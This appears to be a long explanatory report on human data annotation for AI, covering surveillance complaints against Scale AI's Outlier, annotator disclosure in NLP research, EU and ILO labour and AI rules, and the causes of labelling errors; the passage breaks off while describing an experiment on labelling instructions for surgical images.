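*Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), relaying a Reuters report, describes an allegation that up to 19 trackers follow people while they work and that their keystrokes and mouse movements are recorded every few seconds. DiPLab, a research group that supported the complaints, found that someone could turn the resulting file into a video replay of a work session. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that noyb also alleges that trackers linked to TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook send out workers' network addresses and details of the pages they visit. According to the complaints, Persona's facial identity checks are invasive and Scale AI repeats them without explanation. Four workers say they asked for their own data and got no answer.

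Scale AI told The Register that the claims in the complaints were unfounded and inaccurate, and that Outlier discloses its practices and requires workers' consent (Rijo, 2026, *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers*). It told Reuters that its monitoring prevents fraud, protects clients' confidential material and ensures correct payment. It also said that workers themselves switch on the screen recorder for projects that use it.

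According to Popular AI, Outlier's August 2026 notice about the screen recorder gives Scale AI's "legitimate interests" as the legal basis for monitoring, rather than consent, which is a separate ground in the same law. The recorder can take a picture of the screen about once a minute. Workers may refuse it, but then they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

noyb has asked the regulators to investigate and consider fines, but none had ruled by early November 2026.

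The regulators will have to weigh workers' privacy against the need to check who did the work. Keystroke logs can help show whether a worker typed an answer or pasted it. Veselovsky and colleagues needed them to estimate how many workers used a model, and some of Rothschild's requesters used them to catch bots. These uses don't show that an advertising company needs to know which page a worker had open.

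### Records that stay with the platform

A platform can hold a great deal of information about a worker while the people who use the labels receive none. Scale AI's 2025 policy allows it to give customers a worker's name, location, education, languages and other details, to match workers with projects or to show that it has confirmed their identity. But a customer might not ask for these details or pass them on, and a typical label file has no field for them.

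The records also expire. Scale AI keeps its face measurements for up to two years after a worker last uses the service, unless the law requires otherwise, and normally deletes ordinary screenshots after seven days. If a researcher finds a strange pattern in a dataset four years after it was labelled, the evidence of who did the work may no longer exist.

A code for each annotator would let dataset users see which labels came from the same account. For most purposes, this code, along with the annotator's country and language and a note on how the platform checked those details, would be more useful than a name or photo, which users rarely need.

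### "Labelled by native speakers in Britain"

Suppose a company publishes 10,000 online comments, each marked as insulting or not, and describes them as labelled by native English speakers in Britain. The company used a marketplace and set filters for country, first language and an approval rate of at least 95%. For its description to be true of a given label, all of the following must hold:

- The account holder really lives in Britain. Documents and location checks are evidence for this, though an old address can outlast a move.
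- The account holder grew up speaking English. The platform probably has only the worker's own statement.
- The account holder did this task, and did not rent out the account or let a cousin take a turn. A face check on the same day makes this more likely.
- The account holder decided whether the comment was insulting, without handing the decision to a chatbot. No identity check can show this.
- The published label is the one the account holder gave. A reviewer abroad may have changed it, or the company may have filled gaps with a model's labels.

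Suppose, for illustration, that each of the five conditions holds for 95% of the labels. If the failures are independent, the whole description is true of 0.95⁵, or about 77%, of the labels. That share rises to 95% if the same bad accounts cause every failure, and falls to 75% if no two failures affect the same label. One weak condition can matter more than all the others. If annotators used a chatbot for 30% of the comments, roughly the rate in the 2023 summarising task, the description could be true of at most 70%, even if the platform checked every annotator's identity carefully.

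The company could instead write that the labels came from accounts registered in Britain whose holders said English was their first language. It could add when the platform last checked the holders' identities and whether the instructions allowed chatbot use.

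## What is disclosed about annotation, and what the law requires

A requester may know a lot about its annotators and publish none of it. Academic research is the easiest place to check how often this happens, because anyone can read the papers.

### What researchers report about their annotators

In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers published between 2018 and 2025 in the main venues for natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. Their 34 search terms, such as "human evaluation", returned 1,995 papers, of which 1,603 contained annotation by people. They counted each annotation task separately, 2,667 in all, because a single paper may use linguists for one task and crowd workers for another.

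For each task, the team looked for 26 details, including how the researchers had found their annotators, what they had paid them and whether they had released the instructions. The team first did this by hand for 41 papers with 72 tasks. At least two people read each paper and discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled any that remained. This manual work cost about €6,300 in staff time. The team then tested six language models on the same papers and used the best of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro, for the full collection.

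The model's answers matched the agreed human answers 79.9% of the time, while two readers working separately matched each other 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.606 for the model and 0.585 for the readers. These comparisons differ slightly, because an answer that several readers have discussed is probably cleaner than one reader's first attempt. When the team compared the model with the readers' original answers, agreement fell to 74.8%, but alpha hardly changed (0.602).

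So the model was about as consistent as people in reading the papers, but neither was very consistent. Researchers often treat an alpha of about 0.67 as the minimum even for tentative conclusions. People agreed well on pay and demographics, where alpha was above 0.8, and less well on recruitment, expertise and the availability of instructions, which papers often describe vaguely. The percentages for those three details are therefore approximate, even though they are given to decimal places.

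Papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks, the annotators' expertise for 86.5% and the number of items for 86.0%. They released the instructions for only 34.1%, gave annotators' language proficiency for 24.0% and described any training for 18.7%. Without the instructions, nobody outside the project can tell whether a surprising label is a mistake or correctly follows an odd rule. Organisers of medical imaging competitions often don't publish their instructions either.

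Overall, reporting on annotation was little better for tasks where an annotator's background can change the answer, such as judging hate speech or humour, than for other tasks. It was worse when people rated a model's output than when they built a dataset, even though those ratings often support a paper's main claim.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against assuming that an unreported practice didn't happen. A team may have trained its annotators for a week and left this out of the paper. But their search favoured papers that mention annotation prominently, so reporting across the field may be worse than in their sample.

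In 2022 the field introduced the Responsible NLP Checklist, a set of questions for authors about their data, annotation and ethics. To see whether it helped, researchers gave each annotation task t a score of |Rₜ| / |Aₜ|, where Aₜ is the set of details that apply to the task and Rₜ is the set of those that the paper reports. A paper that reports six of ten applicable details scores 0.6. If the task concerns hate speech, five details about the annotators' background also apply, so a paper that reports the same six scores 0.4.

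Average scores rose steadily from 2018 to 2021, moved up slightly in 2022 and then rose more slowly. The team found no evidence that the checklist produced a substantial immediate improvement. Authors may already have been adopting the practices it listed, partly because NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, introduced a similar checklist in 2021. Growth in model evaluation, where reporting is poorer, can't fully explain the slowdown, because scores for dataset creation levelled off at about the same time.

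This is weak evidence that the checklist failed. The comparison is valid only if the earlier rise would have continued without the checklist, and four years is a short period from which to project a trend. The easiest improvements may also have come first.

### Forms for documenting a dataset

Researchers have proposed several standard forms for recording how a dataset was made. Gebru and colleagues proposed datasheets in 2018, modelled on the sheets that accompany electronic components. In a datasheet, the creators explain why they made the dataset, what it contains and how others should use it. The questions about annotators are fairly basic and cover who took part in collecting the data, such as students, crowd workers or contractors, and what they were paid.

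Data statements, which Bender and Friedman proposed the same year for language data, should report the annotators' age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language, socioeconomic status and relevant training. CrowdWorksheets, which Díaz and colleagues proposed in 2022, concentrates on the requester's decisions. Its questions include how the requester worded the instructions, which parts of the task are subjective, why the requester chose these annotators and this platform, what risks the work posed and how the requester handled disagreement.

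For the Brazilians who checked posts for Meta, a datasheet might record that contractors did the work and what they earned, and a data statement might add that they spoke Portuguese. CrowdWorksheets would also prompt the requester to explain its instructions and how annotators could ask about them, from which a user could learn much more about likely errors.

The 2026 audit checked papers for some of the information these forms cover, though it didn't count completed forms. Data statements have included a question about annotators' native language since 2018, yet papers reported language proficiency for only about a quarter of tasks. One likely reason is that the forms are voluntary and take time. A requester that bought its labels through a vendor may not know the answers, and many can't be recovered once the work is over. Requesters can also avoid criticism for low pay or a lack of training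 by leaving those questions blank.

Large AI developers have disclosed less about annotation than the better NLP papers. In the document that accompanied Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic wrote that workers from data platforms compared answers and tested the model's safety, and that it used only platforms committed to fair pay and safe working practices. OpenAI's document for GPT-5, from August 2025, included "human trainers" in a general list of data sources. Neither company described this workforce's size, countries, languages or training. OpenAI does publish its Model Spec, a long account of how its models should behave, and said in 2024 that it intended to use it as guidance for people who label data. Most companies publish less about their instructions, but the Model Spec doesn't show what a particular annotator received.

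### Labelling in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act will require some documentation of labelling. Article 10 applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Their developers must manage training and test data, including its annotation and labelling, in a way that suits the system's purpose. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors.

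Developers must keep a technical file, which under Annex IV has to cover where the data came from, how the developer obtained and selected them, and the labelling procedures. The annex doesn't define "labelling procedures", so one developer might attach the full instructions and records of checks while another writes a short paragraph. Neither provision explicitly requires developers to record the annotators' country, training or pay.

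Regulators can demand the file, and for some products an independent body examines it before sale. Neither the public nor annotators have a general right to see it. Developers must keep it for ten years after putting the system on the market. Platforms may delete their own records much sooner, so a developer that wants to answer a regulator's detailed questions years later will have to collect the evidence while the work is going on.

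An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that have their own EU safety rules. Article 10 won't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to separate vehicle-approval law. The EU must still take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under that law.

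Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have different obligations. Article 53 requires them to publish a summary of the content they used for training, but doesn't mention the people who labelled it. They must also keep technical documentation on where their data came from and how they curated it, and the EU's AI Office can request this documentation.

### Rights for people who work through platforms

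The AI Act deals with the finished system, while the EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 concerns the people doing the work. The directive covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides. It applies wherever the platform is based, provided that the worker is in the EU and the platform uses automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It probably applies to Outlier.

Workers gain a right to know what a platform's automated systems monitor, what they decide and which factors matter most. If a platform suspends an account or refuses to pay, the worker can ask for an explanation and a human review. According to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026), platforms must also declare work in the country where people do it.

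Article 17 requires a platform to tell authorities and workers' representatives how many people work through it, their average hours and income, and which intermediaries it uses. These figures would help test Scale AI's statement that its annotators earn at least the local minimum wage, though only for those in the EU. Article 20 requires platforms to give workers a private way to contact one another, which an annotator could use to ask a colleague about an unclear rule without relying on an unofficial chat group.

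None of this requires a platform to name the client or tell annotators what the labels are for, and none of it gives any information to people who later use the dataset.

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and only four did so in time, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026). The day before the deadline, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) listed Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as having done so and reported that about half of the other 24 countries were debating legislation. The fourth appears to be Lithuania, which *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) groups with those three.

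Germany was further behind. In the autumn its upper house was still asking the government for a draft bill, according to Bronowicka and Kocher (2026) in *Employees without Employers*. Countries that miss the deadline risk fines, but their workers generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until national law includes it.

An international agreement could eventually cover annotators outside Europe. In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted its first convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026 for digital* lists data work among the types of work the convention addresses.

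The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) covers employees and self-employed people, whether they work online or in person. Countries that ratify it must require platforms to give workers clear information about their pay, any deductions and the terms of the work. Platforms must also tell workers, before they start, whether automated systems will monitor or evaluate their work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of automated decisions that seriously harm them, and for access to their personal data.

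Article 5 gives workers a right to leave a situation they reasonably believe presents an imminent and serious danger to life or health, "without suffering undue consequences". De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, thinks this should protect an online worker who stops looking at harmful content. That would matter to annotators who now lose pay if they leave a distressing task early. But De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and a government could read "imminent and serious danger" more narrowly.

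The convention also gives governments considerable discretion. They may exclude limited groups of platforms or workers where substantial problems arise. They must also protect platforms' commercially sensitive information, which a platform could cite as a reason to keep hiding its clients' names. Where platforms use intermediaries, each country must decide who is responsible for what. An annotation company with salaried staff, such as Sama, may not count as a platform.

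The convention comes into force twelve months after two countries have ratified it, which will be June 2027 at the earliest. It binds only countries that ratify it, so a requester in one of them could still buy labels from annotators in a country that hasn't.

### What moderators learned from their own files

Annotators can already use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) to request a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation must normally provide it within a month, or three months for complex requests. The five former content moderators who worked with Tighanimine and colleagues used this right between November 2024 and March 2025. Three had worked for Teleperformance in Kenya and two for Sama. The study lists the Sama workers under Nigeria, though their agreements were with Sama's Kenyan companies.

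The moderators first listed the data they knew their employers had collected. They then asked whether the company held data about them, made a detailed request, and sent up to three reminders when documents were missing. Both companies initially replied that Kenyan law applied rather than the GDPR, but they handed over some records after the moderators pointed to the companies' European operations.

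Teleperformance returned very little. Its online form did not let people request access to their data and a portable copy at the same time, and one reply contained a broken link. All three moderators received a link to their payslips, but two no longer had their login details and the third could not download the files. One moderator never received a contract. The company told this person that it deletes records such as performance reviews and training certificates 12 or 20 months after someone leaves. An investigator checking whether an annotator had been properly trained would need to request the records before then.

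Sama sent four folders of documents to each of two former workers. One worker's set lacked payslips, a performance rating and a page of the confidentiality agreement, though Sama later supplied the page. The uneven results suggest that a company may have had records that are missing from its reply.

The contracts that did arrive contained details outsiders rarely see. Both companies offered bonuses of up to 20% of monthly pay for meeting targets, which the contracts did not specify. Sama renewed one person's contract for a single week. The moderators also said they had to process many items quickly, even though mistakes counted against them.

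Two companies partly complied with the requests, which shows that the method can produce documents. Tighanimine and colleagues present the exercise as proof that workers outside Europe can use the GDPR against their employers, but partial compliance doesn't settle the law, and no court or regulator ruled on the requests. The regulation covers data that a company handles in the course of its European office's activities. That link is easier to argue for Teleperformance, which is based in Paris, than for Sama, which is based in San Francisco and has an office in the Netherlands.

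Even in Europe, enforcement of data protection law in the workplace is patchy. Gaudio and Nogarede (2025), in *Worker Data Rights under the GDPR and Beyond*, drew on reports from experts in ten EU countries and found few cases about software that manages workers. Most cases concerned older issues such as security cameras, company email or unanswered requests for data. The noyb complaints over Outlier also involve unanswered requests.

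A successful request reveals personal data only to the worker who made it. The data may include a contract or a performance score, but the worker isn't entitled to the client's name or the complete labelling instructions. If a confidentiality agreement still applies, the worker may also need legal advice before sharing the file.

### Fairwork's company assessments

The Fairwork project scores employers and platforms using public information, documents from management, meetings with managers, and interviews with workers that last about an hour each. A company can earn up to two points for each of five principles: pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. It can earn the second point only if it has earned the first, and Fairwork gives a point only when it has enough evidence.

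Fairwork gave Sama no points in its first assessment in 2023. Sama then supplied more evidence and made 24 changes or commitments, which raised its score to 5 out of 10. In its follow-up, Fairwork (2025) gave Sama 3.

That drop may not mean that conditions got worse, because in 2025 Fairwork counted only policies already in practice, whereas it had earlier also given credit for promises. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24. Sama also refused visits to its offices and a company-wide survey, so Fairwork interviewed 32 workers found through unions, other contacts and a public appeal. People with complaints may have been more likely to respond. Fairwork doesn't treat its interviews as a representative sample, and it says a missing point may simply reflect a lack of evidence.

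Sama workers said they were sometimes not paid for time spent meeting targets and correcting rejected tasks. This can affect label quality, because it gives annotators a reason to hurry or to avoid admitting that a label needs another look. Sama changed its overtime policy to count such compulsory work as paid time. It also introduced automated targets based on the team's average performance, which it intends to keep in line with normal working hours. Fairwork did not measure whether either change affected accuracy.

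The assessment also supports part of what the moderators found in their files. Their Sama contracts required work outside normal hours without extra pay. Fairwork reports that Sama has now removed such wording from its templates, to match what the company says is its practice of paying overtime. Workers interviewed for the assessment said some unpaid overtime continued.

Cooperative companies can change faster. Fairwork's *AI Supply Chain Evaluation* (2026) covers Tinkogroup, an Estonian annotation company with about 55 contractors, mostly in Ukraine. Tinkogroup forwarded its contractors an invitation to an independent survey. Fairwork received 23 usable responses and interviewed eight of the respondents. During the assessment, Tinkogroup made 15 changes, including adding risk labels to tasks and giving workers a written right to refuse distressing ones. It still doesn't offer paid leave,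 and average earnings remain below estimates of a living wage. Estonia met the deadline for the Platform Work Directive, but the directive doesn't protect people working in Ukraine.

Fairwork did not publish Tinkogroup's score. Its report states in one place that scores are public and in another that a final report need not disclose them. Keeping scores private may persuade more companies to take part, but it makes vendors harder for requesters to compare. Requesters can also infer little about a particular dataset from an assessment of a company's working conditions, since the same company may train one team well and rush another.

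### Privacy and the research-subject question

Disclosing more about annotators can reveal who they are. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that papers on subjective tasks report annotators' relevant background, such as age, gender, country of origin and political orientation, but warn against collecting sensitive information when it is unnecessary or unsafe. If a dataset has five annotators, a colleague may be able to identify all of them from a table of their ages, genders and countries. Broad age groups or totals would usually be enough, and there is no obvious reason to ask annotators about their politics if their task is to draw boxes around cars.

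Codes that link labels to the same annotator are harder to judge, because they also let researchers study the annotator. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers*, by Kaushik, Lipton and London, gives an example in which researchers took existing datasets with anonymous worker codes and trained models to predict which worker had written each item. People who had written text for a dataset thus became the subjects of a later study by other researchers.

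In the United States, whether annotators are research subjects depends on the Common Rule, the federal regulations on research with people, which bind institutions that take federal research money or agree to follow them. The usual definition of a human subject is a living person "about whom" a researcher obtains information by interacting with them and then uses it. If annotators are subjects, an ethics board must review the project or formally exempt it, and researchers can't exempt it themselves.

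Shmueli and colleagues argued in 2021 that all crowd workers in machine-learning research count as human subjects. They found that only 14 of 703 crowdsourcing papers published in leading NLP venues between 2015 and 2020 mentioned ethical review or an exemption. Kaushik and colleagues disagree about ordinary labelling. An annotator who marks cats in photographs provides information about the photographs. They think this annotator should count as part of the research team, because nobody would call a researcher who did the same job a subject of the study. But when researchers compare how two groups of annotators respond to different instructions, the data are about the annotators, who are clearly subjects.

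Universities interpret the rule differently. Whittier College tells researchers that interviews about products or policies may not be research on people. Loyola University's guidance treats any project that interacts with participants and publishes the data as research on people. The same labelling task could therefore need review at one university but not at another.

Treating annotators as colleagues is a convincing reading of "about whom", but it could leave them with little protection. Unlike a typical colleague, a self-employed crowd worker may have no employer, no contract and no one to complain to. Workers whom the law treats as neither research subjects nor employees can lack the protections of either group, even when the work is upsetting.

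Kaushik and colleagues also identify a loophole in ethics review. One team can collect labels without studying the annotators and publish them with anonymous codes, and another team can analyse the annotators without ever contacting them. Ethics review may not be required for either team, though it would be for a single team that did both. In their example, crowd workers provoked a chatbot into unsafe replies, and the researchers developed categories of offensive language. Others could use these categories to infer which workers were inclined to write which kinds of insult. A requester can reduce this risk by considering such uses before releasing the codes, and by telling annotators at the start that other researchers may study their answers.

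## How annotators come to make errors

Suppose a photograph in a driving dataset shows a man sitting on a bicycle at a red light. A parked car hides most of his left leg, but the tip of his shoe is just visible on the road below the bumper. The annotator has to label him as a pedestrian or a rider. "Rider" would be an error under a common rule for such cases, which counts anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024, *Ambiguous Annotations*).

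### Four steps to a label

Survey researchers divide answering a question into four steps: understanding it, recalling relevant information, forming a judgment, and choosing one of the available answers. People can skip a step or return to an earlier one. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, apply this model to labelling. A failure at any of the four steps could lead an annotator to choose "rider".

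The annotator may take "rider" in its everyday sense, a person on a bicycle, and never look for the foot. Survey respondents tend to skip instructions and definitions, especially when they think they already know a word, as most people do with "rider".

An annotator who has read a rule still has to recall it when it applies, perhaps three hours and several hundred images later. Schwirten and colleagues warn that a very long guide can itself cause errors because annotators can't remember all its rules.

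The annotator then has to apply the rule to the picture. A hurried annotator sees one foot on its pedal and settles for the first plausible answer, without checking under the bumper for the other foot as a careful annotator would. Survey researchers call this shortcut satisficing. Eye-tracking studies have found survey respondents taking a similar shortcut by not reading every option in a list.

Finally, an annotator may reach the right answer but enter a different one, by accident or deliberately. Some survey respondents start answering "no" once they learn that "yes" brings follow-up questions. An annotator paid by the image would have a similar reason to choose "rider" if choosing "pedestrian" opened a form about age and posture.

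The requester receives the same label whatever caused the error, so they can't tell from it whether to reword the rule, shorten the guide, allow more time or change the form.

Survey researchers developed this model mainly for people answering questions about themselves. Annotators usually judge something else, and may answer the same question hundreds of times in a row. Eckman and colleagues therefore present many of the model's applications to labelling as hypotheses. In later course slides, *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) suggest that the repetition may make annotators even more prone to such problems than survey respondents.

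### Five sources of trouble

A requester can't observe an annotator's thinking. Harvey and colleagues start from what the requester can change, and distinguish five sources of error that need different remedies.

The word *error* here refers only to an annotator's failure to follow the instructions. Interviewees mostly put this down to tiredness or bad habits, not cheating. For example, someone sorting film reviews into positive and negative might go by keywords and mark "not bad at all" as negative. The requester can give feedback, retrain the annotator or discard the labels.

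*Ambiguity* means that the instructions don't determine the answer. One interviewee's team was marking gender stereotypes in trial transcripts, where people constantly interrupt each other. The team was unsure whether to count a stereotype that ran through an interrupted exchange once or three times. The remedy is a clearer rule, and the team decided to count it once. That made it easier for annotators to agree, but the team could no longer measure repetition, which probably affects how strongly a stereotype influences listeners.

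*Impossibility* means that the data don't contain the answer. If the car had hidden the man's shoe completely, no rule about feet would have helped. Requesters sometimes remove the necessary information themselves. Another interviewee wanted crowd workers to judge the clarity of websites' terms of service. Stripping out the web code would lose the bold type and font sizes, but leaving it in would make the text harder to read. The remedy is to prepare the data differently or drop the item.

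Dropping items can make a model less accurate in some cases, though. Schwirten and colleagues trained a pedestrian detector with and without the figures they predicted annotators would disagree on most. Without them, the detector raised fewer false alarms and did better on pedestrians who were mostly in view. It did worse on those more than 40% hidden, because the team had removed a disproportionate number of hidden people. Two of the four researchers work for Quality Match, a company that specialises in annotation quality.

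*Subjectivity* means the answer depends on the annotator's own values or beliefs, as when people decide whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions or more precise categories. This makes sense if the requester wants everyone to apply one standard, such as a social network's rules. But if the requester wants to know how people's reactions differ, stricter instructions would remove that information from the labels.

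The fifth source of error is the annotator's *identity*. A chatbot's choice between two replies is useless to a requester who wants human preferences, even if a person would have made the same choice. The requester has to screen out the wrong annotators, but this is difficult because platforms can't always identify who did the work.

To tell these sources apart, Harvey and colleagues suggest having annotators label some items again later. Annotators who contradict themselves were probably careless or unsure. Those who repeat their answers but disagree with one another probably hold different views, though they may have misread the same rule in different ways. By one count, only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research report this check.

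A button for items that can't be labelled could help separate unclear instructions from missing information, but annotators may seldom use it. Eckman and colleagues cite an experiment in which half the annotators had a "don't know" option and chose it less than 3% of the time.

### When requesters treat disagreement as carelessness

According to Harvey and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that annotation managers often treated every label with low agreement as an error. The managers rejected the work of large groups of annotators and didn't pay them.

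If the instructions are unclear, new annotators will probably split in much the same way as the old ones. Rejecting the minority can make matters worse, because it leaves only annotators who happened to share the majority's reading. Agreement then rises though the instructions are still unclear, so the requester loses the sign of a problem.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, tried to measure how much disagreement comes from each source. They write the error that annotator i makes on item j on occasion t as

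εᵢⱼₜ = βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ

where β is the difficulty of the item, ρ is the annotator's stable tendency, such as expertise or strictness, and σ is momentary noise from fatigue or distraction. Carelessness could appear in ρ or σ, but not in β.

They applied this to 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had written down their reasons. Two months later, the same four judged all the labels and reasons without knowing whose they were.

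When Chew and colleagues treated the consensus label as correct, the chance of error varied more between items (standard deviation 0.74 on the model's scale) than between annotators (0.30) or occasions (0.22). The odds of a wrong label were nine times as high for ambiguous items as for the rest, so a typical annotator would mislabel roughly 35% of ambiguous items and 6% of the others. Some of this gap arises because the researchers used the same annotators' answers to identify the ambiguous items.

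When they then treated each annotator's own later verdict as correct, the differences between items almost vanished (0.05) and those between annotators were much larger (1.19). Annotators were also less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous items than on clear ones. Carelessness does not explain this well, since people who had not been paying attention would presumably have noticed some of their errors on a second look.

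Chew and colleagues conclude that the annotators held different but coherent readings, and that a single correct label suits this task poorly. Their figures support a more mixed conclusion. In a further analysis of who accepted whose labels, differences between items accounted for about four times as much variance as the tendency of particular pairs of annotators to see things alike. The study also covered only four people doing one task, so it can't show how common such differences between annotators are elsewhere.

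Their practical advice holds even if that conclusion is wrong. The requester should clarify the items and instructions if certain items confuse everyone, and should consider keeping separate labels if annotators differ in stable ways.

### Random and systematic errors

Repeated labelling tends to cancel random errors, because they differ from annotator to annotator, but it makes systematic errors look correct. The same cause can produce both kinds of error.

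| Cause | Mostly random when | Systematic when |
|---|---|---|
| Fatigue and haste | annotators lose concentration at different moments | they take the same shortcut, such as going by a keyword |
| Unclear class boundary | they fill the gap in different ways | one reading seems natural to nearly everyone |
| Missing context | they guess | what they can see points them all to the same wrong answer |
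| Preceding items | each annotator gets a different order | all of them get the same order |

Errors caused by momentary fatigue are the closest to purely random. An unclear boundary is most dangerous when annotators all interpret it the same way. If the instructions never mentioned feet, nearly everyone would call the man at the red light a rider, and a requester who had meant otherwise would get the same wrong label from all five annotators.

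Personal habits are harder to classify because their effect depends on how the images are assigned. If 50 people each label a random share of the images, the errors of one unusually strict annotator will look like scattered noise. But if that annotator labels every image from one city, a model may learn that pedestrians look different there.

### Errors caused by the order of items

A label can also depend on what the annotator has just seen. After a very hateful post, a merely rude one may seem harmless, which psychologists call a contrast effect. In an assimilation effect, the annotator's judgment of the next item shifts towards the earlier one. Beck and colleagues found in 2024 that annotators were less likely to label a tweet hateful or offensive when it appeared later in the sequence. Their experiment could not show whether contrast, boredom or something else was responsible.

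Pandey, Purohit and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling and mitigating human annotation errors to design efficient stream processing systems*, propose forgetting as a mechanism. They borrow a distinction from psychology between mistakes, which people make because they haven't properly learned a category, and slips, which they make although they know it. The team assumes that a category becomes harder to bring to mind while an annotator sees only items from other categories. The probability of an error is then

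p = γ / (1 + e^(−αt + λ))

where t is the time since the annotator last saw an item from the category. The error rate rises with t towards a ceiling of γ, while α and λ determine how quickly it rises and where it starts.

In a laboratory study, three graduate students sorted 800 tweets about Hurricane Harvey into categories such as damage to infrastructure and offers of help. Their accuracy fell as the gap since the last tweet in the same category grew. But long gaps were rare, and one student agreed poorly with the other two. The rarer categories may also have been harder, which could explain the drop in accuracy.

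A crowd experiment examined that last problem. Annotators sorted a sequence of about 20 tweets, three of which concerned people affected by a hurricane. These three came fourth, sixth and last, with 15 tweets from other categories before the last one. The team rotated the same three tweets through these positions, so a harder tweet couldn't account for the result. Among the 44 annotators in the analysis, the error rates were 32% in fourth position, 18% in sixth and 48% in last. The last rate was significantly higher than the average of the other two (p = 0.03).

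A second sequence, with 38 annotators, spaced the three tweets evenly. Pandey and colleagues expected errors to fall as people learned the category, but the rates were 13%, 25% and 18%.

The result for slips is suggestive, but it rests on 44 people and three tweets. The long gap came at the end of the task, so annotators might just have been tired. That seems unlikely after about 20 tweets, especially as the last of the evenly spaced tweets also came late and caused far fewer errors. The exact curve is less certain than the general idea. With the values the team estimated from the crowd experiment, the formula gives an error rate of about 34% after the long gap, well below the 48% they observed.

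The team also designed a method for choosing which tweets to show. It holds back a category when that category might crowd out the others. In simulations, this produced more accurate classifiers than two standard methods. However, the simulated annotator forgot categories according to the team's own formula, so the simulations aren't evidence that real annotators forget this way. When the simulated annotator never forgot, the method had no advantage.

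Eckman and colleagues recommend showing items to each annotator in a different random order. Earlier items will still influence how annotators label later ones, but they won't bias every annotator's labels in the same direction. Requesters can't do this if they use active learning, in which software selects the items that would improve the model most.

### Whether "human-induced error" is a fair name

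Every error described here is literally human-induced, since people also write the instructions, crop the pictures and set the deadlines. But readers will probably take "human" to mean the annotator, who is responsible for only some of these errors. By Harvey and colleagues' definitions, an annotator who follows the instructions exactly can still produce a bad label because of ambiguity, impossibility or subjectivity.

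Requesters can reasonably argue that some errors are not their fault. Some annotators ignore clear instructions or click through tasks as fast as they can. Requesters also cannot foresee every case, and Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite set of rules could cover every pedestrian. Pandey and colleagues add that social scientists tend to blame the categories too readily when annotators disagree, and overlook how hard it is to learn the categories and apply them consistently over time.

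Even a genuine slip can depend on the requester's choices. The requester decides how long the guide is, and the requester or its software decides the order of the items. Annotators can't always set their own pace, as with the Brazilians who checked posts for Meta.

A fairer test of who is responsible for an error is whether other competent annotators would have labelled the item correctly with the same instructions, picture and time. If most would have, the error is the annotator's, but if most would have failed too, the requester is the one who can fix the problem. In either case, the annotator can go unpaid on platforms that pay only for approved work.

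## How instructions and examples change the error rate

Instructions are easier for a requester to change than anything else that can spoil a label. Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2022), in *Labeling instructions matter in biomedical image analysis*, surveyed professional annotators at five annotation companies. They kept 298 of the 363 replies after removing people who contradicted themselves or failed an attention check. The annotators named poor instructions as the main cause of problems in their daily work, ahead of trouble concentrating (50%) and poor input data (45%). Most wanted requesters to put more time and resources into writing instructions.

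The survey alone is weak evidence, because annotators have an interest in blaming whoever wrote the task. But requesters in the same field do seem to neglect instructions. Rädsch and colleagues checked 96 tasks from medical imaging competitions registered with the field's largest society in 2020 and 2021. The society's form asks for the labelling instructions. The team excluded 20 tasks whose organisers had a good reason to withhold them, for example to prevent cheating, and found that 76% of the rest reported no instructions.

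### Three sets of instructions for the same surgical images

The team then tested how much instructions matter. The images came from videos of keyhole surgery, and annotators had to outline each surgical instrument. The researchers used 234 video frames, choosing about half of them to cover particular conditions, such as motion blur, poor light or crossing instruments. Four companies and Mechanical Turk each labelled every frame four times under each of three sets of instructions, which makes 234 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 14,040 labelled images. In total, 864 annotators took part, 156 from the companies and 708 from Mechanical Turk, and each of them saw only one set:

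- The minimal text had 168 words on seven slides and covered only the most common cases.
- The extended text had 446 words on ten slides. It added detail, counterexamples and uncommon cases, such as writing on the screen that hides part of an instrument.
- The version with pictures had 961 words on 16 slides. It added marked-up example images and some rare cases.

To score an outline, the researchers compared it with a reference label using the Dice score, which measures how far two areas overlap:

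Dice = 2 × (area in both outlines) / (area of one outline + area of the other)

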